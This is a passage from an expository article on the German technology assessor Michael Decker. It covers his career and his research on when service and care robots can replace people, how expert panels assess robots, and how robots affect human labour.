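# Michael Decker: career and work on the assessment of robots

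## From physics to technology assessment: Decker's career

Michael Decker, born in 1965, is a German physicist who turned early to technology assessment (TA), the study of a technology's possible effects on society, carried out before and while the technology spreads. He worked in Karlsruhe for more than two decades, and since 1 June 2025 he has directed the Deutsches Museum in Munich, a museum of science and technology. He is known mainly for his work on the assessment of robots. He began in 1997 with a paper on whether robots can replace people, co-wrote a study of robotics with experts from several disciplines in 2001, and returned to the subject in 2017 with a paper on service robots and human labour.

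### What technology assessment is

The idea of technology assessment (TA) came from the United States Congress, which founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because its members wanted an independent view of what new technologies would do. Decker (2010), in *Interdisziplinäre Zusammenarbeit in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, quotes the founding law's demand for "competent, unbiased information" on physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. The European Parliament and many national parliaments have since set up similar offices. People now use the name for so many activities, including risk communication and early warning, that Decker (2007), in *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, suspects it may be impossible to define. He still uses a definition he helped write in a European Union project of leading assessment institutes,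 which describes TA as a "scientific, interactive and communicative process" meant to help the public and politicians form opinions on the societal side of science and technology. Assessors contribute knowledge but do not make the decision, and in Decker's view they have neither the means nor the mandate to make it.

Technology assessment includes forecasting but also covers questions that a forecast doesn't answer. Once a forecaster has estimated how many care robots hospitals will buy in ten years, an assessor still has to ask who gains and who loses, whether anyone can justify the purpose of the robots, and what a legislature could do about them. Assessment is also broader than safety testing, in which an engineer measures a robot arm against a standard to find out whether it will injure someone. Even if a robot passes every safety test, an assessor still has to ask whether an old person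 should have to accept it as a carer. Decker groups risk analysis with feasibility and cost under a technical perspective. He adds a societal perspective, which covers the actors and where they will clash, and a political one, which covers laws, research funding or tax incentives and the side effects of each.

Decker has worked in a free institute and in one that runs a parliamentary office. Where technology assessors work determines whom they advise. Offices attached to a parliament answer its members' questions. They stay strictly neutral, and they have a fair chance of influence because the client already cares about the answer. A free institute picks its own subjects and may take sides, but it then has to persuade ministries, companies or the public that the matter deserves attention now. This is harder because a technology is easiest to steer early in its development, when hardly anyone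 outside the laboratory has noticed it.

### Heidelberg, Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, Freiburg

Decker studied physics at Heidelberg with a minor in business and economics, according to a short CV published online by Deutsche Telekom, and received a doctorate in the natural sciences (Dr. rer. nat.) there in 1995. He then held a postdoctoral position at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), according to his Technical University of Munich profile, *Prof. Dr. Michael Decker*, and afterwards moved into technology assessment.

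Decker moved from physics to technology assessment at the Europäische Akademie in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, a spa town south of Bonn. The Academy was a non-profit company owned by DLR and the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, and had existed since 11 March 1996, according to the district's yearbook, Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler (2008). The philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann was its director, and the federal research ministry helped fund projects. In a press notice, *Petra Ahrweiler new Director of European Academy Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler GmbH* (2013), the Academy said it studied the consequences of scientific and technological advances for individuals, society and the natural environment, mainly in the medium and long term. Its series of working papers covered topics including climate prediction, xenotransplantation and the concept of the gene.

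Decker must have arrived in the first years. His robotics paper in that series dates from November 1997, and in December 2006 he looked back on ten years of work with Armin Grunwald. Grunwald's CV, DeGEval's *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*, lists him as deputy director of the Academy from 1996 to 1999. Decker says he came to TA only in Bad Neuenahr, and that Grunwald's writings did much to interest him in it.

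The Academy ran all its projects the same way. In a preliminary project, its staff broke a problem down, decided which disciplines it required, and picked an expert for each. The experts then met as a group. They first presented the views of their own disciplines, then worked these into common chains of argument, and finally drew up recommendations for politics, science and the interested public. Citizens did not take part. Surveys can measure whether people accept a technology, but Gethmann and his colleagues asked whether a person or group can fairly be expected to accept it in the general interest. They held that experts could answer this by giving reasons anyone could inspect. Elsewhere in Europe, assessors were involving lay people through consensus conferences and citizens' juries, partly because they thought this more democratic. Critics could easily ask the Academy who had entitled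 a group of professors to say what others must put up with.

Decker led three of the Academy's projects, which became the basis of his habilitation, the German qualification for a university professorship. He completed it in 2006 at Freiburg's Faculty of Applied Sciences, where Grunwald held a chair from 1999 to 2007. Grunwald supervised the work, and the philosopher Peter Janich was second reviewer. The Academy published the framing text in January 2007, which is why the habilitation is dated to either 2006 or 2007.

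Its subject is how experts from different disciplines can reach a joint result, also the theme of a book he had edited in 2001. Everyone in the field agreed that assessment needs expert knowledge, but also knew that somebody can produce a counter-report to any expert report. Yet Decker complains that the people developing methods of technology assessment had worked almost entirely on involving non-experts, and had hardly addressed how the experts themselves should work together. He still wanted citizens to take part at a later stage. In the outlook he goes a step beyond the Academy's house rule and proposes giving the experts' finished arguments to a citizens' panel, whose members could challenge them or add arguments the experts had missed, ideally with the experts in the room to answer.

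After Decker left, Petra Ahrweiler, who became director in April 2013, added research on innovation to the Academy's work. In June 2014 the Academy took the name EA European Academy of Technology and Innovation Assessment (EA European Academy, 2014).

### Karlsruhe

In 2003 Decker joined the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, which Grunwald had headed since October 1999. The institute took its present name in 1995 and traces its history to a study group for systems research that Helmut Krauch set up in Heidelberg in 1958. It is the largest institute of its kind in Germany, with more than 110 researchers. Since 1990 it has also run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament. From 2005 it coordinated a group of institutes that did similar work for the European Parliament. It also publishes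 a journal for the field.

In 2004 Decker became deputy head of ITAS. The English timeline on the institute's website lists him as "Director of TAB" from 1 January of that year, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Grunwald's CV lists him as head of TAB continuously from 2002, and ITAS's *Professor Michael Decker appointed as collegial head of institute* (2015) gives Decker's post as deputy head of the institute.

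Decker became professor of technology assessment in November 2009. On 1 October, the University of Karlsruhe had merged with the Research Center Karlsruhe, the parent body of ITAS, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). TUM places the appointment at the "Technical University of Karlsruhe", the older name for the university that became part of KIT. The chair belonged to KIT's Institute of Philosophy, but Decker had trained in other subjects. His library record in IxTheo, *Decker, Michael 1965-*, lists physics and economics as his fields of study. IxTheo is an index of theological literature that also covers his writings on hospitals and dementia care.

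Searches for Decker's papers can turn up work by namesakes. Another Michael Decker also worked in Karlsruhe, on mobile computing, and author databases mix the two up. The CSAuthors entry *Michael Decker* lists the 2017 paper on service robots and labour alongside papers on laser metal deposition and on a virtual model of a mansion in Florida.

Decker's new chair led to public appearances. In November 2012 he returned to Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler to speak about robots at the town hall, in a series of talks the Academy held for local people. According to the Academy's report, idw's *Roboter* (2012), he asked the audience to view the high expectations of robots soberly. He said specialised robots were already helping people with narrow tasks in industry, farming, medicine and the military, but humanoid helpers for the household or for nursing were not ready for use, and it was an open question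 whether society would accept them. He wanted ethicists and sociologists to be involved in every step of the development. The audience's questions were mostly sceptical.

Decker was officially joint head of ITAS for one year, less than accounts of that period tend to suggest. ITAS announced on 22 June 2015 that KIT had appointed him second head alongside Grunwald, who had started the process. By KIT custom, such an appointment counts from the month after the senate's decision, so the official date is October 2014. On 1 October 2015, a little over three months after the announcement, Decker became head of KIT's Division II, and Grunwald went back to leading ITAS alone. The ITAS news pages of *Technikfolgenabschätzung – Theorie und Praxis* (2015) add that Decker's work at ITAS was suspended while he led the division.

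Division II covers informatics, economics and society. KIT's executive board had proposed Decker, and the division's council elected him unanimously for five years. He stayed for nearly ten, so KIT must have renewed the term. It was a much larger management post than any he had held before. The division had 110 professors and about 1,200 employees in all, according to KIT's *Michael Decker New General Director of the Deutsche Museum* (2025). He was also responsible for two programmes, on digital technologies and on the design of energy systems, of the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large research centres. He had promised in 2015 to keep close to TA, and he continued to speak about it. For a conference on nanotechnology at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in September 2023, he prepared a talk on the difficulty of assessing new and emerging technologies. The slides, Decker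 (2023), in *Emerging and enabling technologies*, still list ITAS next to his name.

During the Karlsruhe years he also took on several advisory posts. KIT's short CV (*Kurzlebenslauf*) lists him as a full member of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, and as spokesperson of the Network for Technology Assessment, which links institutes in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and held its first conference in Berlin in 2004. He chaired the federal research ministry's advisory board on "innovation and technology analysis", the ministry's term for work close to TA. He also headed an advisory board at the Association of German Engineers (VDI). KIT calls it "Technik im Dialog" (technology in dialogue) and Deutsche Telekom calls it "Technology and Society", and it is unclear whether these were two boards or one. Much of this work is advice on which research to fund and how engineers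 should talk to the public. It let him advise at the early stage when, by his own account of TA, advice is most useful.

### The Deutsches Museum

Decker became director general of the Deutsches Museum on 1 June 2025 and was formally inaugurated in Munich the next day. He succeeded Wolfgang M. Heckl, who retired after more than twenty years. Junge Welt's *Fundierte Erfahrung* (2025) reported that Markus Blume, the Bavarian minister for science and the arts, explained the choice by citing Decker's scientific qualifications and management experience.

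The museum dates from 1903 and receives about 1.5 million visitors a year. It employs about 550 people and has its main building on an island in the Isar, along with four other sites. It is legally a self-governing public institution supervised by the Bavarian government. According to the Deutsches Museum, it is also a research museum, funded jointly by the federal and state governments, and belongs to the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes. The director general has overall responsibility and sets the strategy for exhibitions, collections, research, archive and library. The commercial director, Henrik Häcker, manages the museum with him.

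The post comes with a full professorship at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang M. Heckl* lists Heckl's subject there as science communication. Decker's chair is for "Science Communication and Technology Assessment", which adds his own field to the title.

He explained the move publicly by saying that the two jobs overlap. In a remark KIT published as he left, he said he had already been doing there what he wanted from the museum, "not just showcasing technologies" but discussing their good and bad consequences for society. He has since spoken outside the museum's own programme, for instance at the festival of the technology community 1E9, whose speaker profile, *Michael Decker*, introduces him as director general. His research interests at the university now include ways of communicating science "in participatory formats and in museums", according to TUM.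 At the Academy, by contrast, the public saw the experts' recommendations only after the experts had agreed on them.

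## When can a robot replace a person?

### The robot as a means to an end

Decker treats a robot as a means to an end, because people build robots to get something done. A person who vacuums a living room is also a means to an end, in this case a clean floor. If a machine can deliver the clean floor, it replaces the person as the one who acts in that setting. Since a chapter he published in 2000, Decker has called this the replaceability of the human being, and he ties it to a specific context of action. He doesn't try to answer whether robots can replace humans as such, because that question leaves out the end and the setting. According to Decker, roboticists mostly want to replace one partial ability. More than two decades after the chapter, Decker (2022) still devoted a part of *TA – Substitution und Kooperation*, a talk at a safety forum in Wuppertal, to "Ersetzungsverhältnisse" (relations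 of replacement).

Decker's best example is the underwater robot used after the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010. As he recounts in "Who is taking over?", his chapter in Funk and Irrgang (2014), *Robotics in Germany and Japan*, the robot cut off a torn pipe and lowered a containment dome over the leak. The goal was to seal the leak, and no diver could have worked at that depth without elaborate protective equipment. The 2001 robotics study that Decker co-wrote calls such machines "expansion robots" because they let people act beyond a barrier. The barrier can be distance, as in space, or tiny scale, or danger, as in bomb disposal and the dismantling of nuclear plants. The study recommends that governments promote these robots comprehensively. This makes sense in the oil-leak case, because the operators know both oil leaks and robots, an employer can train and examine them,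 and there are no passers-by on the sea floor.

Decker speaks of replacement here even though nobody had the job before. He is using the word more broadly than usual, but this shows that replaceability in his sense doesn't imply that anyone becomes unemployed.

Robots that take over an existing service raise harder questions. A robot that cleans a railway station, guides museum visitors or helps in a nursing home works among people who know nothing about robotics, including some who have to deal with it and others who just pass by. Engineers can rebuild a factory hall around a robot, but they can't do the same with everyday life. People will also compare the robot's service with what a person used to provide.

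### How experts reach a joint answer

A roboticist can find out whether a machine cleans windows. An economist works out how large the windows must be before the machine costs less than a window cleaner, comparing its purchase price and maintenance with the cleaner's sick leave and breaks. A lawyer asks who pays for a broken pane, and an ethicist asks whether there is work, such as nursing or bringing up children, that people don't want to hand over at all. A robot can pass one of these tests and fail another, so Decker holds that no single discipline can settle replaceability. In a talk described in acatech's *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans*, he illustrated the general point with the expansion of a train station in southern Germany, which gets commuters to work faster but leaves the neighbours with noise and less green space.

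Bringing the right experts together doesn't ensure that they reach a joint answer. *Interdisciplinarity in Technology Assessment* (Decker and Wütscher, 2001) collects twelve chapters on this problem, with parts on method, advising politicians and public participation. Decker and Miltos Ladikas then edited *Bridges between Science, Society and Policy* (2004), which came out of the EU project "Technology Assessment in Europe". Its contributors compiled a set of methods, with advice on choosing among them, and developed a framework for evaluating an assessment's impact.

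Assessors choose a method based on the technology, the state of the political debate, the public mood and how close the products are to market. When Decker applied these criteria to the robots of the mid-1990s, he found no political debate and a public that was more curious than afraid, even a little disappointed that real robots fell short of the ones in films. Robots that would meet bystanders existed only as laboratory prototypes. He concluded that more knowledge was needed and that an expert panel was the right way to supply it.

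A panel works only if it stays small, and Decker puts the upper limit at about ten people. Since every discipline has sub-disciplines with something to add, the organisers rank them by relevance. For the 2001 study they made a researcher in artificial intelligence a full member, commissioned a separate paper from a specialist in comparative law, and invited an expert to a session to cover prostheses wired to the nervous system. Decker prefers established scholars because panel members have to present schools of thought in their field that they reject, which is hard for younger researchers, who build a career by defending their own position. He also admits that well-known names draw more attention to a study.

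The members first have to agree on terms. An automatic garage door has a sensor, a controller and a motor, so they had to say what else a machine needs to count as a robot. "Autonomous" also means different things to an engineer, a philosopher and a lawyer. The members then question each other. The lawyer wants to know whether a self-directed robot counts as a thing, an animal or an agent acting for someone, and the engineer has to describe the machine in terms the lawyer can use to decide. Outside experts from the same disciplines meet in person to review the work at the start, middle and end. They review it together because someone who reads only the legal chapter can't tell whether the lawyer asked the engineer the right question. Where a field is split, the organisers also invite an opponent. They don't expect the two sides to agree, but the other members can see how much the dispute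 matters for the joint result.

The method is weakest at the start, when somebody decides which parts of a messy problem the panel will study. Decker and Armin Grunwald wrote in the 2001 book that even very good work can hardly make up for a wrong choice at this point. Peer review doesn't help much either. Reviewers can check a lawyer's reading of the law, but no discipline has a standard for judging whether a study of care robots should have focused on legal questions or on loneliness.

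### Three places where robots work

In 2011 Decker, Dillmann and five other colleagues in Karlsruhe published *Service robotics*, a plan for a new assessment. They chose three cases and ordered them by how much the robot's users can be trained.

The first case is farming. A farmer can adapt a cowshed to a milking robot and send the staff on a course, with an exam if necessary. Cows are still a problem because no engineer can describe them completely, and customers and cyclists who come onto the farm are another. Even so, manufacturers had sold about 15,000 agricultural robots by 2008.

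Driver assistance is the middle case. Drivers need a licence and are supposed to read the manual, but almost anyone must be able to drive, so they can't all be trained as robotics experts. Pedestrians and cyclists have had no training at all. The case for handing over part of the task is still strong. Ignoring right of way, driving too fast and following too closely accounted for about 40% of accidents with injuries in the German statistics the group used. In rear-end collisions with injuries, Bosch found that 20% of the drivers braked too late, 50% braked too gently and 30% didn't brake at all.

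Private homes come last. Children and sick people may be unable to read a manual or give the robot sensible instructions, and older users may overestimate what it can do. Every flat is also different, so the robot has to do most of the adapting itself.

Sales at the time fitted this order. Of the 77,000 service robots that the group counted as sold for commercial use by 2010, 30% went to defence, rescue and security and 25% to agriculture, where trained people supervise them. In the review essay *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen*, Decker (2022) uses figures for 2019 from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. Sales of service robots grew by 32% that year to 11.2 billion US dollars, with 47% of the revenue from medical robots, mostly for surgery, and about 43% from logistics. These figures can't be combined with the earlier one to calculate growth since 2010, because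 the earlier one counts all machines sold up to then, not a single year's revenue. Decker remarks that surgery and logistics are ultimately production outside a factory hall, since a hospital can fit out an operating theatre for the robot, as a company can a warehouse.

People also bought 23.2 million private service and household robots in 2019, including vacuum cleaners. That was far more than any other kind of robot, although the 2011 group had ranked the home as the hardest setting. Training evidently matters less when the task is narrow and anyone can see whether the machine has done it.

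### A vacuum cleaner and a carer

The 2011 group proposed examining service robots from technical, economic, legal, ethical and psychological perspectives. The assessment of a vacuum-cleaning robot differs from that of a care robot in each.

In technical terms, the robot vacuum cleaner can replace a person for this purpose if it cleans the floor without damaging the furniture, making too much noise or taking too long. Decker adds elsewhere that it should cover the whole floor and recharge itself. An engineer can write similar criteria for parts of care, such as bringing a glass of water. But a carer is also expected to be friendly and helpful, and it is unclear what an engineer would measure to assess that.

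The nature of services makes it economically difficult to replace people with robots. A customer can judge a service only by using it, and the provider can't store it, because it is produced and consumed at the same time. Robots need standardised processes, but services vary from one occasion to the next because people take part in them. Vacuuming is already close to standardised, while care is not. Using a robot in care also costs well more than the purchase price, because someone has to adapt the building and pay staff who can operate the machine. Decker and colleagues ask whether those who bear the costs also receive the returns. With a vacuum cleaner, the same household usually does both. In care, an insurer, the operator of a home and a resident may each pay for something that benefits one of the others, and Decker notes in his 2014 chapter that such a mismatch can justify state intervention.

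Farm, cleaning and care robots all raise the legal question of who is liable for damage. Unlike the other two, care robots must also meet the special requirements of social law for the old, the sick and the disabled, some of which come from the constitution.

Hardly anyone has an ethical objection to a robot that vacuums. For care, the group starts from the forecast that more people will need it and fewer will provide it, which could make robots desirable. They write that a machine acts in the role of a carer only in an "as-if" mode. To decide what would count as success, they ask when a service provided in this way would still be "keeping the meaning" of care, a question they left open in 2011. The description of a KIT project on the same subject, *Interdisciplinary technology assessment of service robots*, is much firmer: attentive service includes kindness, courtesy and compassion, "which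 a robot cannot provide".

If that is right, a robot can replace a carer in single tasks but never in care as a whole. Decker takes a similar view in his 2022 essay, where he calls care a social interaction and says robots can't ensure comprehensive care alone, so they have to work with people. He also draws on nursing scholars who describe good care as a mix of general rules and a feeling for the individual case.

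Decker reports a reply to this from the philosopher Janina Loh's introduction to robot ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that a robot is functionally equivalent to a feeling being if it simulates feelings well enough to draw the same reactions from those around it. On this view, a patient soothed by a robot's gentle voice has received what a gentle nurse would have given. The argument holds for the patient's reaction, but it fails if the patient wanted somebody to care about him, because his reaction then rests on a mistake. The dispute is therefore about whether friendliness is an effect the service should produce or an attitude the carer should have, and no engineering test can settle that.

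Psychologists study how people and machines interact, including which tasks stay with the person. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need a face, but when researchers asked users what character it should have, they wanted it to be calm, cooperative and systematic. People who may be confused or frightened have to be able to understand a care robot, so many roboticists have thought it should look human.

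### Does a robot need a human shape?

In a 2014 chapter, Decker sorts the reasons for building humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Some builders pursue an old dream of making artificial people, which he traces back to Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player in the eighteenth century. Others want to learn how humans work. Neither motive concerns whether a robot can replace a person. A third group makes the testable claim that a human shape helps the robot serve its purpose better.

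The case for humanoid robots rests on two observations. Doorways about 80 centimetres wide, stairs and door handles suit the human body, so a robot with similar dimensions can use them without rebuilding. People also know how to behave around other people. They keep an arm's length away, and when they carry a table with someone, they adjust to the other person's movements. Neither observation requires a robot that anyone could mistake for a human. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, which Decker takes from Karl MacDorman and Hiroshi Ishiguro, a humanlike appearance can help cooperation, but too close a likeness may do harm by seeming eerie.

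The research on service robots that Decker reviewed in 2012 had mixed findings. Most test subjects preferred robots that didn't look human, ideally small ones. But when Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues questioned 30 residents and 30 staff of an old people's home, the respondents wanted a silver robot about 1.30 metres tall with arms, legs and a head. The home had no robot, so they were imagining one. People also don't always prefer the robot that works best. In an experiment by Jennifer Goetz and Sara Kiesler, a robot with either a funny or a serious manner encouraged people to exercise. They liked the funny one better but exercised better with the serious one.

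By 2022 Decker was reporting that developers in Japan, which has a reputation for enthusiasm about humanoid carers, had turned to improving wheelchairs and nursing beds, partly because users hadn't accepted the earlier robots.

### What happened when people tried the robots

The most realistic trial in the 2012 review is WimiCare, a German project. For 14 days, a driverless transport vehicle moved goods around a care home and an assistant robot offered residents drinks. Diego Compagna and colleagues judged that the vehicle could significantly relieve the staff. Residents let the robot speak to them and took a glass of water from it, and those with mild or moderate dementia showed no fear of contact. Yet in interviews the residents never commented seriously on whether they wanted such machines in their home. Compagna and colleagues saw this as a problem with their method, because they had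 brought the machines in for such a short time. A two-week trial can show that residents will accept a drink from a robot while it is new, but not whether they will still do so months later.

Other researchers studied acceptance in small groups. At the University of Auckland, a talking robot called Charles helped take the blood pressure of nearly 60 people, some aged 45 to 65 and some older. Age made little difference to their attitudes, but men were more positive than women. Another team held discussion groups with people aged 66 to 85 and lent some of them a robot for about a week. The team found that social robots could improve well-being, but that existing ones were mainly for health.

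Sibylle Meyer asked older people in Germany about several uses of service robots, and more than half approved of such robots. Vacuum and floor-wiping robots ranked highest. Health monitoring, fitness coaching and communication ranked in the middle, and humanoid household robots for complex tasks ranked near the bottom. This ranking supports the distinction between robots that clean floors and robots that care for people. Many respondents also feared that their relatives would leave them alone with a machine.

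Robert and Linda Sparrow, two Australian critics of care robots, doubt that such results carry over to ordinary use, because a commercial robot has to be more robust, reliable and affordable than any laboratory test requires. This objection applies more to the Auckland study than to WimiCare, which took place in a working care home, though with the developers on hand. The Sparrows also object to the starting point, complaining that society treats old people as a problem to solve and overlooks what they want. Decker concluded from the research as a whole that assessors need separate studies for each context, as his definition of replaceability would suggest.

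### Who sets the question

The Sparrows' complaint applies to Decker's method. A panel of professors can describe the law of nursing without knowing what it is like to be lifted out of bed by a machine. In the old people's home that Broadbent and colleagues surveyed, the residents wanted a robot to call the doctor, remind them of their medicine and help them out of chairs. The staff wanted it to remind residents to drink and to escort them to meals. An expert who asked only one group would have assessed a robot that did not do what the other group wanted.

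Decker's defence of the panel is reasonable. Experts who have already settled their differences waste less time when they meet the public, and assessors could learn from comparing the experts' recommendations with those of a mixed group. The 2011 plan includes a study by social scientists of how carers and patients respond, but only as an optional extension of an expert-based assessment. That seems too little for a service whose definition is disputed.

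Decker argues in his 2022 essay that inviting users to take part is not enough by itself. Research funders often ask for a robot, and the applicants have largely settled its design before anyone talks to a nurse. If the proposal says "robot arm on a nursing bed", users can change details of the arm, but they can't ask for a different robot or for no robot at all. The developers may then complete the project successfully but give carers little they need. Consultation is even harder when patients have dementia.

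The people affected would therefore have to take part when assessors choose the question, before the experts start work. Decker cites Grunwald, who had argued that participation is a duty at this stage. Decker's own suggestion is looser, since assessors could hold the experts' discussion either before the wider process that includes users and citizens or as part of it. If the experts go first, they may have chosen the question before the others take part.

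## Robots and human work: substitution or cooperation

A robot that fetches water or watches over sleeping residents can change a carer's job without replacing the carer. Decker examined such changes with two colleagues at KIT, Martin Fischer, who studies vocational education, and the economist Ingrid Ott. *Service Robotics and Human Labor* (Decker, Fischer and Ott, 2016) discusses whether service robots take over work that people did before (substitution) or do part of it and make people more productive at the rest (complementarity). The article came out online in October 2016 and in print in 2017. It is conceptual and presents no new data. Half of it is about the labour market and half is about work science, the study of how people carry out their tasks.

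German assessors first looked at robots as a threat to factory jobs. Car makers broke the work into single steps, automated as many as they could and left people with "residual activities". Some companies later decided they had gone too far and created more meaningful jobs, often in teams.

### When costs decide

The paper begins with a model in which people and machines are perfect substitutes, meaning they can produce the same output at the same quality. A company picks a degree of automation between 0%, where people do everything, and 100%, where machines do. As it automates more, it spends more on robots and less on wages. It stops where the total is lowest, which is where the next step of automation would cost as much as the wages it saves.

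Decker and colleagues place this lowest-cost point somewhere between using only people and using only machines. That makes sense if each step of automation costs more than the one before, because a company automates the easy tasks first. If every step cost the same, the cheapest choice would be all people or all machines. When robots become cheaper or wages rise, the company automates more.

The model suits a factory where a machine takes over a repetitive job, but it can't represent cooperation, because in it neither a person nor a machine affects how much the other can do. When a robot lifts a patient while a nurse steadies her, for example, the nurse gets more done because the robot is there.

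### Routine and non-routine tasks

Decker and colleagues classify the work that machines might take over using a grid that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003. It sorts tasks by whether they are routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. Tightening the same bolt all day is routine manual work, and adding up invoices is routine cognitive work. Lifting a frail person out of bed is non-routine manual work because each lift is different, and choosing a treatment is non-routine cognitive work.

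Industrial robots mostly took over routine manual tasks, which put unskilled workers under pressure. This fits the economist Zvi Griliches's idea, published in 1969, that machines complement skilled workers more than unskilled ones. Service robots and networked machines are now moving into non-routine and cognitive tasks as well. Autor and his co-authors classed driving through city traffic as non-routine, but ten years later Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that a machine could do it.

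Decker and colleagues conclude that people and machines are substitutes in the early phases of a technology and become complements as it advances. The grid doesn't support this. A machine that can handle non-routine tasks might either help the person who does them or replace that person. In the same passage, Decker and colleagues call the consequences for the labour market "quite unclear".

### A formula with four inputs

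They then write down a production function, which gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = A·H^α·[a(bR^θ + (1−b)L^θ)^(ρ/θ) + (1−a)M^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

- Y is total output.
- R is the quantity of robots, and H, M and L are the quantities of high-, medium- and low-skilled labour.
- A is general productivity, which favours no input over another.
- α is the weight of high-skilled labour in output.
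- b is the weight of robots against low-skilled labour, and a is the weight of these two together against medium-skilled labour.
- θ (theta) sets how easily robots and low-skilled labour can replace each other.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily the combination of robots and low-skilled labour can replace medium-skilled labour.

Neither θ nor ρ can exceed 1, the value for perfect substitutes. Decker and colleagues count values from 0 to 1 as substitution and negative values as complementarity. The dividing line is 0 because the elasticity of substitution, which for robots and low-skilled labour is 1/(1−θ), equals 1 at that point. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers, the two are substitutes when companies respond by raising the ratio of robots to workers by more than 1%, and complements when they raise it by less.

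The paper puts no numbers into the formula, so this added example uses values that keep the arithmetic short. Let A be 1, let α, a, b and ρ all be 0.5, and start with one unit of every input. The number of robots then rises from 1 to 3. The table shows how this changes the marginal product of each kind of labour, which is the extra output from adding a little more of that labour. In a competitive market, wages tend to follow marginal product.

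| Change in marginal product | θ = 1 (perfect substitutes) | θ = −1 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled labour | −29% | +84% |
| Medium-skilled labour | 0% | 0% |
| High-skilled labour | +21% | +11% |

When θ is 1, three robots and one worker do as much as four workers would, so one more worker adds little. When θ is −1, the robots are of little use without enough workers. One worker is too few for three robots, so another adds a lot.

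High-skilled labour gains because it multiplies everything else in the formula, so anything that raises output also raises its marginal product. Since this benefit is built into the formula, the formula can't be used to test whether robots help surgeons or engineers. The effect on medium-skilled labour is zero only because the chosen values make ρ equal to 1−α. With a higher ρ, medium-skilled labour would lose.

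Substitution in this sense also doesn't have to hurt anyone. If θ is 0.25, robots and low-skilled workers count as substitutes, but in this example the marginal product of low-skilled labour rises by 16%. It falls only when θ is above 0.5, because below that the growth in output outweighs the competition from the robots.

Complementarity doesn't guarantee jobs, because employment depends as much on demand as on θ. The formula takes the number of workers as given and has no term for demand. If a robot lets each carer look after twice as many people, but no more people want care, half the carers lose their jobs even though those who remain are more productive. Decker and colleagues write in their conclusions that more efficient cooperation could eliminate half the jobs in a service segment.

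### What people and robots do best

The work-science half starts from the fact that customers of a service meet whoever performs it, whereas car buyers can't tell whether robots or people built their car. Like Fischer's 2012 article on service robots, it divides the subject into the organisation of work, the tasks and the technology.

Decker and his co-authors study the tasks using contrastive task analysis, a method from the psychologist Walter Volpert. The engineer asks what people do well and what machines do well, then designs the machine to supply what the person lacks. Normally, an engineer who wants to automate a job would list what the worker does and build a machine that copies it.

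Robots are good at precise work, including in places and at hours that are hard on people. The task has to be standardised to a degree, but it also has to vary, because otherwise a simpler machine will do, as a washing machine does for laundry. Looking after small children is at the other extreme because it requires empathetic responses to whatever the child does. Decker and colleagues see the best prospects for robots between these extremes, in tasks that damage people's health, are done at night or exceed the strength of old, sick and disabled people.

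Better technology allows people and robots to share tasks in this way. Industrial robots work inside cages because they are fast and heavy. Newer robots stop when somebody touches their arm, and users can program some of them by moving the arm or demonstrating the task. Staff without technical training can then direct the robot, and their knowledge of the work becomes more valuable.

Decker and his colleagues warn against handing decisions to the robot as well, because of what they call the automation paradox. As long as everything runs normally, the staff have only draining routine work to do. When something goes wrong, they suddenly have to make a difficult decision, and the better the machine usually works, the less practice they have had. A night nurse who has followed a machine's alerts for two years may no longer notice without an alert that a patient is getting worse. Decker and his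 colleagues therefore want service staff to keep control of decisions, which also raises the question of who may overrule whom.

### Low pay in care

Even a robot that does a task well has to be worth its price. Using care work as an example, Decker and colleagues see little reason for care homes to replace carers with robots on a large scale as long as pay is poor and foreign workers fill the vacancies. If a shortage develops, they expect robots to be a "limited option" that works alongside carers, partly because people may not accept a robot's help as care. This doubt had already caused a controversy over Paro, a robot seal for people with dementia.

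*Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) reports that the median monthly salary of full-time workers in care for older adults in Germany rose by 61.6% between 2014 and 2024, compared with 43.1% in health and nursing care as a whole. Part of this rise is inflation. The paper also cites a forecast that Germany could be short of up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049. Both developments strengthen the economic case for care robots and, according to the paper's cost model, should lead to more automation.

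### Who comes under pressure

Decker and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a general forecast of how service robots will affect jobs. They do cautiously suggest that people with a medium level of education are "more likely" to come under some pressure, because robots are unlikely to gain much of the market for simple services, where human labor is cheap.

This is surprising because the formula pairs robots with low-skilled labour. It also differs from what Ott wrote alone in 2012, when she expected robots to replace only low-skilled workers, as milking robots do on farms, and thought service robots would probably create more jobs than they destroyed. The joint paper contains neither expectation and doesn't discuss the change.

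The authors' point about cheap labour resolves the contradiction, because the formula shows what a robot could replace, not whether anyone would pay for it. A robot may be able to do everything a cleaner does and still cost more than the cleaner. But this protects low-skilled workers only while robots are expensive. In the authors' first model, a company automates more whenever machines become cheaper. Their expectation therefore depends on 2016 prices, and they don't say at what price it would stop holding.

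The formula also allows for robots to put pressure on medium-skilled workers in another way, which the paper doesn't discuss. If ρ is 1 and θ is −1 in the example above, the marginal product of medium-skilled labour falls by 11% while that of low-skilled labour doubles. In a care home, for example, an assistant with a lifting robot could do work that used to require a trained nurse. Low-skilled workers would then gain from the robots at the expense of people with more training.

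### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The expectation is about machines that lift, clean, carry and watch. Findings on generative AI, which produces text, images and code, can't confirm or refute it because they mostly concern different jobs. The most useful recent evidence comes from nursing homes in Japan, where the government has promoted care robots for years.

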